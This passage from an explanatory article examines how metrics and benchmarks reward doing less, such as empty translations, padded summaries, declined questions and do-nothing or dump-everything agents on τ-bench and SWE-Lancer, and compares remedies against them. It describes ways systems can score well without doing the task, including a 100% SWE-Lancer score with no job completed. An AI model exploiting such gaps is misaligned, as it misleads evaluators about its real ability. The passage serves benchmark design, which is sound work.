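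A has the lowest claim precision of any output with a defined score. On recall, A scores above the short outputs but below the copy, and recall does not penalize padding. F1 still ranks the copy and the padded version above A. A ranks first only on the metric in the last column, which requires both a list of key facts and a suitable word limit.

A metric that fails one of these checks can still be useful, but not as the only metric for ranking or training systems.

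Similar checks work for other tasks. For a question-answering benchmark, the evaluator can score a program that declines every question and another that answers only one easy question. For an agent benchmark, the evaluator can run an agent that takes no action and one that returns everything it can find. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that returned nothing. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, without completing any of them. Their checklist for benchmark designers includes tests for guessing and for listing every possible answer.

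The experiments on translation suggest also testing a metric by searching for the highest-scoring output, instead of only scoring examples that a person thought of. Years of ordinary use had not shown how often translation models ranked the empty string first, because ordinary search rarely found it. An evaluator can have a model write many summaries of the same source, then read the one with the highest score. If the highest-scoring summary gets shorter or more repetitive as the number of candidates grows, training a system on the metric will probably have the same effect.

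### What each remedy still lets through

Evaluators have tried several ways to make it harder to score well by doing less, but each still leaves some way to raise the score without serving the reader.

| Remedy | How it works | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed denominator | Divides by all tasks or all key facts | Guessing and padding |
| Paired measures | Reports accuracy together with the share attempted | Readers quoting only the better figure |
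| Minimum-content gate | Rejects output below a set standard | Output that barely meets the standard |
| Fixed budget | Compares outputs of the same length, or under a shared limit | Filler, cramming and a badly chosen limit |
| Length-matched baseline | Compares the score with that of a simple program at the same length | Very short output that beats a weak baseline |

A fixed denominator removes the benefit of skipping tasks, because a skipped task counts the same as a failed one, but it encourages guessing for the same reason. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but the evaluator must choose its size, and on hard questions answering nothing may then score higher than every real system. For summaries, where the denominator is the list of key facts, training on recall alone encourages padding.

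Paired measures let a reader see whether a system got its accuracy by declining. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) insists that accuracy on answered questions must always be read together with coverage, the share of questions the model answered. The two determine the rate of wrong answers over all questions:

wrong ÷ all = coverage × (1 − accuracy on answered questions)

In the example with ten questions, answering seven gives 0.70 × (1 − 0.77), or 0.16. Two numbers don't produce a ranking unless one system is better on both, and people tend to pick just one of the numbers. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, but Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that its headline figure is often accuracy alone.

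Stahlberg and Byrne tried versions of a gate, a fixed length and a length correction on the same translation model. Their gate required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This ruled out empty translations, but many of the highest-scoring translations that remained were only 30% to 50% of the source's length. They concluded that the underlying bias toward short output remained. A gate based on content can fail in a similar way. The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding accepted most of the inadequate answers in its own test set.

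The other two approaches worked better. The table shows results for the 48% of sentences on which the slower searches could finish. The length ratio compares the length of the output with that of the human translation.

| Search method | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, ten candidates | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exhaustive, at the length of the human translation | 37.9 | 1.01 |
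| Exhaustive, with the score divided by length | 36.4 | 1.03 |

Fixing the length gave the best translations, but it required the length of the human translation, which isn't available when a system translates a new sentence. For summaries, the evaluator can choose the length, though no single limit suits every source.

Dividing the score by length corrected the average output length without using a human translation, but quality remained below that of ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that this method does not fix the underlying fault in the model.

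A length-matched baseline can favour very short summaries, as the random-sentence correction for ROUGE does. Agent benchmarks can instead use an agent that does nothing as the baseline. On τ-bench's airline tasks, that agent scores 38% and the GPT-4o agent scores 35%. Subtracting the baseline gives −3 points, which would correctly show that the 35% was not evidence of skill, but would also hide any tasks the GPT-4o agent completed by acting. Reporting possible and impossible tasks separately would show both, since the agent that does nothing should fail nearly all of the possible ones.
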